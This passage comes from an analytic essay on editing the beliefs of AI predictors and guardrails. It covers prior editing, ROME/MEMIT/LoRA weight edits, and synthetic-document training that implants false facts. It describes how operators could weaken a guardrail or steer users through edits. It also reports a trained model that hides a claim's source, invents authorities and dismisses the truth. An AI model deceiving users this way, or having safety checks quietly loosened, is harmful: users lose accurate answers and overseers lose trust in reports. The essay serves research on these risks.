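The philosopher John Earman worried that later hypotheses would get smaller and smaller shares of the catch-all's probability, until new ones stood little chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a definite probability. As a result, they can compare the hypotheses on the list but can't say how probable any of them is overall. This suits an inspector who wants to know which explanation is best, but the predictor has to return a number, and the guardrail needs one for its estimate of harm. To get those numbers, both would have to assume that the truth is already on the list.

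A second difficulty is that anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits past data perfectly. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that under Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal, a reasoner may fail to converge on the true hypothesis, even if somebody has proposed it, because new false hypotheses can always be tailored to the latest data. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data collected before it was proposed. The inspector could then add the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated, but the five positive results would not count in its favour. She would have to test it by dipping a strip in clean water.

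This is a good rule for operators too. Under it, the new hypothesis about C would keep its probability of 0.1, and the probability of C would fall only to 0.855, until a different kind of assay showed whether the hypothesis was right. The drawback is that a good explanation of old data has to wait for new data, which may never come in a field such as history.

### What an edit does to the safety argument

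Bengio and colleagues' argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor relies on a neutral prior. Their proof would still hold with an edited prior, but its conclusion would mean less, because the proof measures danger by the posterior that follows from that prior. With C at 0.95, the guardrail withheld the answer about a paint containing C. With C at 0.05, it would let the answer through, as it did for the paint containing D. The predictor would then count as safe under the edited beliefs even if the paint harmed the painters.

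Editing the prior can also make the guardrail less cautious. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the data led the posterior to favour an explanation involving a hidden malicious agent, the guardrail would become more cautious, because that explanation makes harm more probable. An operator who found such warnings inconvenient could lower the prior for such explanations, and the guardrail would release more.

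The formal test for consequence invariance would not detect any of this, because the prior determines which swaps of possible futures count, and the exact posterior passes under any prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the test guarantees neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. They note that if the prior were already certain of one self-consistent set of forecasts, a predictor that gave those forecasts would pass. In their example of a number that moves up or down depending on the forecast, forecasts that steer the number toward 5 could then pass, though the test excludes them under an even prior.

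The written requirement has a similar gap, because it covers the training process but does not mention the prior. But elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out letting the results of deployment influence which predictors are selected in future. A developer does this by editing the prior because the answers had unwelcome effects, retraining, and repeating until the effects improve, even if no single training run contains a forbidden signal.

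This kind of selection becomes powerful when a developer tries many priors. Suppose one in 1,000 reasonable-looking priors produces a predictor whose answers steer customers toward the developer's products. A developer who picks one prior without regard to sales has a 0.1 percent chance of getting such a predictor. A developer who tries 1,000 priors has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. If the goal were to increase sales, the developer would probably keep that predictor, even if nobody had intended or noticed the steering.

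Operators can still learn from what happens after deployment. If painters fall ill after using a paint that the predictor rated as safe, operators can add a record of the illness to the next dataset, where it would shift the predictor's beliefs only as far as its likelihood ratio warrants. If operators instead edited the prior because the illness was expensive or embarrassing, the edit could be any size.

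### Reasons recorded in advance

A defender of prior editing could reply that an edit should be judged by the reason for it. Somebody has to choose the original prior, including the language in which the predictor measures a theory's length, and may choose poorly. If the operator has reasons for the edit that bear on the truth, and records them before seeing the new answers, the edit should be no more suspect than the original choice.

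If only one in 362 compounds in C's chemical family were toxic, a prior of 1/362 would be correct, and so would the answer of 0.05. But the operator must have learned that rate from somewhere, and could add the records behind it to the dataset. If they are already there, the predictor may have taken the low rate into account, in which case lowering the prior by hand would count it twice. Editing the prior is better suited to faults that no record can repair, such as a missing hypothesis or a prior of zero.

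An advance record is most useful if it lists everything the edit is expected to change. For C, it would have to include the fall in trust in the assay to 0.047 and the fall in E to 0.524. A chemist who had seen the assay classify 200 known compounds correctly would object at once. The record should also include a test, so that the two priors are compared on accuracy rather than on whether anyone liked the effects. If a laboratory runs a second, independent kind of assay on C, with the usual error rates, the probability of a positive result is 0.905 under the original prior and 0.095 under the edited one. Either result would favour one prior over the other by about 9.5 to 1.

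Honest, well-documented edits can still add up to a biased predictor if the operator looks for faults only in unwelcome answers. Suppose bad assumptions have led the predictor to give 100 harmless compounds a 0.95 probability of being toxic and 100 toxic compounds a probability of 0.05. The expected number of toxic compounds is 100, which is correct. A company reviews only the answers that block its products, finds the 100 harmless compounds rated as toxic, and corrects each probability to 0.05 for sound reasons recorded in advance. The predictor now makes half as many mistakes, but all the remaining ones favour the company, and the expected number of toxic compounds has fallen to 10 when there are actually 100.

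Recording the reason for each edit does not prevent this bias, because it comes from the choice of which answers to examine. The company would need to choose answers at random, or by a rule fixed before anyone saw them. It would also need to put equal effort into finding both kinds of error: toxic compounds predicted to be harmless, and harmless compounds predicted to be toxic.

For a question that no measurement can settle, such as why a ruler started a war 500 years ago, there may be no way to test an edit. Two historians could each record an honest argument for a different prior. The operator could then train a predictor on each and publish both answers, so readers could see how much of the disagreement comes from the priors and how much from the documents.

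## What happens when a trained network is edited

A trained network does not contain its prior as a set of numbers that an operator could rewrite, although the previous section treated the prior that way. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the prior and the dataset determine the target answers for training, but training produces only weights. To edit a belief, an operator has to find a change to the weights that produces the new answer, and the network's other answers may or may not change as they should.

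### Where a network keeps a belief

Suppose the network answers 0.95 when someone asks whether compound C is toxic. The network calculates that number each time rather than storing it in a single weight, and the weights it uses also help to produce its answers about other compounds, paints and wars. An exact calculation would start from a prior of 0.5 and the error rates of the assay, but the network need not represent the prior or the error rates separately, so an operator who wants to lower the prior may have no separate value to change.

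It is hard even to say what an ordinary language model believes. Hase and colleagues point out that such models can express uncertainty in two ways. A model might give the answer "toxic" a probability of 80 percent, or it might always write "toxic, I am 80 percent sure." An edit that raises the probability of the answer to 95 percent may not change the confidence the model states in its text.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to measure the strength of a model's belief, which philosophers call its credence. They take the question "Is it the case that C is toxic?" and add up the model's probabilities for every reply that assents and for every reply that dissents:

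credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

If the assenting replies have a total probability of 0.57, the dissenting ones 0.03 and the evasive ones 0.40, the credence is 0.57/0.60, or 0.95. The measure does not work for a model that lies about what it believes.

A language model may also have no single set of beliefs. It learned from text by many authors and may express their differing views in different contexts. Hase and colleagues note that an edit might then change only the views of one simulated author. They also doubt that a few extra training steps could amount to rational belief revision, because a model that learns to predict a fixed body of text never has to revise its beliefs in response to new information.

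Bengio and colleagues' predictor avoids some of these problems because it outputs a probability and its training data separate what people say from what is true. But it is still a neural network, so operators would have to edit it with the same kinds of methods.

### How the methods change an answer

Suppose an operator wants a network to complete the prompt "Compound C is" with "harmless." Locate-and-edit methods first look for the place in the network that produces the old answer. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. It has four steps:

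1. The operator runs the prompt and records the network's internal activity, then runs it again with random noise added to the words "compound C," so that the old answer disappears. Restoring the recorded activity one piece at a time shows which pieces bring the answer back. For facts about named things, they are often in the middle layers, at the last word of the name.
2. At that point, a matrix of weights W turns an input vector k, which represents the subject, into an output vector that carries information about it. The operator estimates k by averaging over several texts that mention compound C.
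3. The operator searches for a new output vector, v\*, that makes the network answer "harmless."
4. The operator changes W so that it turns k into v\*.

In its simplest form, the change in the last step is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v\*, as intended. The output for another subject, with input vector j, also moves by (v\* − Wk) times (k·j)/(k·k). This fraction is zero when j is at right angles to k, so the output stays the same. If the fraction is 0.3, the output moves 0.3 times as far as the output for C. ROME's full formula includes a correction that limits the edit's effect on inputs the network often receives. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

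Under the formula, an edit spreads according to how similar two vectors are inside the network, whereas Bayes' rule requires a change to spread according to how strongly one claim bears on another. Networks often represent related things in similar ways, so the results may sometimes agree, but the method does not ensure it. The network does use the edited matrix when asked whether paint containing C would injure a painter, but the operator chose v\* only to make the network output "harmless," which may not affect the part of the calculation that predicts injuries.

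Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, does not require the operator to locate the fact. The operator keeps W fixed, adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, and trains only those two until the network gives the new answer. For example, if W has 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 4 million weights, but a rank-one change is the product of a column of 1,000 numbers and a row of 4,000, so training adjusts only 5,000 numbers. The low rank limits how complicated the change can be, but training on the request alone does not specify what should happen to any other answer.

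### A test against a Bayesian standard

To test whether an edit changes a network's other answers correctly, researchers need to know what those answers should be. Hase and colleagues made this possible by training a network from scratch on data from an artificial world and fitting an exact Bayesian model to the same data.

The world was built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and described in a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) covering 47,000 subjects. Some properties depended on others. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation, and where they were born affected their probable citizenship. The corpus stated each of 100,000 facts ten times, and up to four of those statements were deliberately wrong. It also contained sentences with "and," "or" and "not," and sentences that called other sentences true or false. The 83-million-parameter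 network went through the corpus about five times and memorized more than 90 percent of the facts.

The Bayesian model mostly counts sentences. Suppose there are only two possible schools, and seven of ten sentences say a person went to the first. The model adds one to each count, which gives the first school a probability of 8/12, or 0.67. It treats an edit as extra observations, either 1,000 or just enough to raise the new answer's probability to 0.95. Adding 1,000 observations of the second school lowers the probability of the first to 8/1,012, or 0.008.

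The model then uses this to update its prediction of the person's occupation. If 60 percent of the first school's students become architects and 10 percent of the second school's do, the probability that this person is an architect should fall from 0.43 to 0.10.

Hase and colleagues edited the network in 5,000 test cases, applying rank-one LoRA to the same kind of matrix that ROME changes. The table covers the cases where the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question about the same subject. Accuracy is the share of cases where the network's answer matched the Bayesian model's, and error is the average difference between their probabilities.

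| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A related fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same property of another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| A different property of another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits always produced the requested answer and hardly affected other subjects, but when the answer to a related question should also have changed, the network almost never got it right. One edit changed the network's answer about where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most probable occupation in this artificial world should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network did not make that change. Across all 5,000 cases, including those in which the related answer should have stayed the same, accuracy on related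 facts fell from 0.93 to 0.76.

The edits did not even carry over to other statements of the same fact. The network completed the sentence about Coates with the new university, but still did not treat the claim that she had studied there as true. A measure of this kind of inconsistency rose from 0.40 to 0.52 across all cases.

Editing worked better when the researchers inserted a correct fact that the network had failed to learn. Accuracy on those facts rose from 0 to 1.00, while accuracy on related facts fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. But the inconsistency between a fact and the claim that it was true rose even more, from 0.33 to 0.54.

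Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method, although earlier studies had found it competitive with ROME. Their network was tiny by current standards and did not seem to handle "not" or "true" correctly even before editing, so editing did not cause all of the incoherence. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and that a different Bayesian model would give different targets.

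Still, the result is almost the opposite of the ideal Bayesian model's in the previous section, where changing the belief about C also changed beliefs about the assay and compound E. If an edit lowered the probability that C is toxic from 0.95 to 0.05 but affected nothing else, the predictor would still give a painter using C a 0.2855 probability of injury, although its new belief implies 0.0245.

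Here the failure makes the guardrail too cautious, but it would be dangerous for compound D, which is toxic even though the predictor gives that a probability of only 0.05. An operator who discovered the switched tubes could edit the answer about D to 0.95. If the forecast of injury stayed at 0.0245, the guardrail would keep releasing answers about the paint containing D, even though the predictor's answer to whether D is toxic was now 0.95.

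### Editing real models under realistic conditions

Developers of editing methods have often reported success rates close to 100 percent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods could correct language models' actual mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets, edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong, and asked it those questions again. The average success rate for Llama 2 7B was 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent in earlier kinds of test.

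| Method | Approach | Success on Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 61.1% |
| ROME | Locate and edit | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Locate and edit, for many facts | 55.2% |
| MEND | A second network predicts the change | 33.3% |
| WISE | Added memory | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Added memory | 1.2% |

Most of the gap came from how earlier researchers had scored the answers. They used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies each correct word before the model predicts the next one. For example, if the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married and the answer is Horacio Coppola, a model that gets "Horacio" wrong still receives "Horacio" as a clue to "Coppola." The researchers also cut off each response at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors that followed. The cutoff made a large difference for GRACE and WISE, whose edited models often gave the right answer and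 then added false information.

These scoring problems matter less for a predictor that returns a single probability, so the 38.5 percent figure cannot be applied to it directly. Two other findings are more relevant. ROME's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 58.5 to 41.1 percent when the researchers rephrased the question. Average success fell to about 10 percent after they made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, as an operator would over months of use.

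### Training on documents about a false world

An operator can also change what a model believes by training it on many documents written as if the new claim were true, a method called synthetic document finetuning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has reported using it as one of three steps in aligning its models.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with two others. They tested whether models treat an implanted fact like their other knowledge by checking whether the models used it in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as they represent true statements.

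They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they described in detail a world in which it was true, then had another model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the trained model would not bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they also tested the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts they wrote for each fact, and AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly.

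AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Prompting worked well in related tasks, but the models often stopped asserting the claim when someone challenged it. Synthetic documents worked best, though the result depended on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and looked like true knowledge inside the network |
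| An event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and three of five looked like true knowledge |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenge, but remained distinguishable from true knowledge |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Affected some answers, but often gave way under challenge |

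The findings about the network's internals come from a separate experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity. The probe might respond to some quirk of the synthetic documents, so a fact it can pick out is not necessarily one the model disbelieves.

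An implanted belief can be inconsistent across tasks. In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated it. By contrast, a reasoning model trained to believe that cakes bake best at 450°F considered the usual advice of 350°F and still chose 450°F. Overall, longer reasoning had little effect on implanted beliefs.

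Success under challenge is harder to interpret for many of the later events. The unedited model already found the false versions plausible, partly because the true events were surprising, so the training had little disbelief to overcome. Across all 24 facts, the probability the model gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly it held the claim afterwards. Egregious facts also needed more varied documents. For one of them, agreement was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent when the researchers reused 2,000.

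In this respect the training resembles Bayesian updating, in which an improbable claim needs more evidence. But the models did not weigh their sources as a Bayesian would. Whether the documents named credible people and institutions, fictional ones or none made no clear difference. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Pythia learned more from a source that had been reliable, although Pythia could compare that source's statements with correct answers.

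Synthetic documents may also spread a belief more widely than an edit does because they spell out its consequences. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when researchers asked directly about the fact, but much less well when they asked about its implications. To correct the belief about C this way, an operator would need to know beforehand what the correction implied for paints, illnesses and insurance claims, and to have documents written about all of them.

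The method would be especially unsuitable for the predictor of Bengio and colleagues. Contextualization would store each document as a record that somebody asserted its contents. If the records named laboratories that did not exist, the operator would have fabricated evidence. If they truthfully stated that a language model wrote all 40,000 documents at the operator's request, a good predictor would treat the documents as about equally probable whether or not C was toxic, so its answer should hardly change.

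### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Training a separate model for each fact is slow and can do other damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in that field each time, and then tested it on new facts.

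An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. By this measure, success on simple questions about new facts rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When a user challenged the implanted beliefs, they were weaker than those from separate training on each fact. But the new method preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which separate training had damaged.

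An operator could withdraw a correction made with this method by removing it from the prompt, but the score rewards the model for hiding where the claim came from. In one example, the model presented the supplied fact as established knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated. This training removes the information a reader would need to judge the answer, which a supposition of the kind described earlier preserves by keeping the operator's assumption visible next to it.

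Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version of the model to stop mentioning the prompt. They warn that this version's scores are harder to trust because its training rewarded the behaviour that the tests measured. To check for hidden disbelief, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. They found no sign of it in the trained models, but this is only indirect evidence of what the models believe.

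Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give a further reason for caution. They used synthetic documents to give a model a more favourable view of a certain kind of behaviour. The new view passed a range of tests, but when they trained the model further, it did not have the effect they intended on what the model learned. Documents meant to override an old association, as a correction usually must, influenced later training less predictably than documents that created a new one.

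### Whether an edit is a change of mind

A toxicologist who reads a laboratory log and stops believing that C is toxic revises her belief in response to evidence. Hofweber and colleagues argue that an edit to a language model is different because it is an outside modification, not the model's response to evidence, so it is neither a rational nor an irrational step for the model. They do not think Bayesian rules for changing beliefs apply to present language models, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for such a model.

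Hofweber and colleagues do think that some models have beliefs that ought to be coherent. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it predicts the text, true or not, so they deny that its internal states are beliefs. Later training for truthfulness can give those states the further function of being true. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model trained this way should avoid them, whether its beliefs came from training or from an edit.

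Suppose a predictor gives 0.95 to "C is toxic" and 0.05 to "C is harmless," and an edit lowers the first to 0.05 without changing the second. The two probabilities now add up to 0.10. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to explain what is wrong with this. It adds up the squared errors of the two answers. If C is toxic, the edited answers score

(1 − 0.05)² + (0 − 0.05)² = 0.905

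They score the same if C is harmless. Answering 0.5 to both questions would score only 0.5 in either case, so the predictor could be more accurate without learning anything about C. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is.

The operator could make the answers coherent either by restoring the first probability to 0.95 or by raising the second to 0.95. Choosing between these changes requires evidence about C.

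Ordinary training changes a network from outside, just as editing does, so outside modification alone does not distinguish an edit from rational revision. In an edit, the operator chooses the target. When a predictor is retrained with a new laboratory log, the target is the posterior given the larger dataset, so Bayes' rule provides a standard for the change even if it does not describe how the weights move.

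### What retraining does to an edit

If the exact posterior for C is 0.95, an edit that sets the network's answer to 0.05 leaves the answer 0.90 away from the value the network is trained to give. An edit to 0.04 would meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of an unjustifiably confident answer. Their results about accuracy and safety concern networks as training produces them, so they do not cover a network that is edited afterwards.

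Later training on unchanged data would tend to undo the edit, for the reason given earlier. If developers start the next version from fresh weights, the edit is lost, because it existed only in the old weights. If they continue from the edited weights, how quickly the old answer returns depends on how often training includes questions that bear on C. Related answers that the edit didn't change could speed up its return, because they are still consistent with C being toxic.

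No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by editing a network and then continuing its original training on unchanged data. Jose and Stastny's result suggests that implanted beliefs can behave unpredictably in later training, but the later training in their experiment had a different purpose from the original training. The prediction therefore rests mainly on the form of the training objective. A real network might keep an edit for a long time if the training data rarely covered the subject.

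Retraining would not reverse every edit. If the network answers 0.95 where the exact posterior is 0.6, an edit to 0.6 matches the training target, so further training should preserve it. But an operator can seldom calculate the exact posterior. An operator who could calculate it for C would probably also want to correct other answers affected by the same poor approximation, and further training could correct those even if a single edit missed them.

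An operator who finds the log showing that a technician switched the tubes for C and D can change the target itself by adding the log to the dataset. If retraining is months away, it may be reasonable to edit the network's answers about the two compounds in the meantime and to record the edits publicly. These edits may not change the network's forecasts of injury, so the operator would have to block answers about the paint containing D by some other means until the new version was ready.
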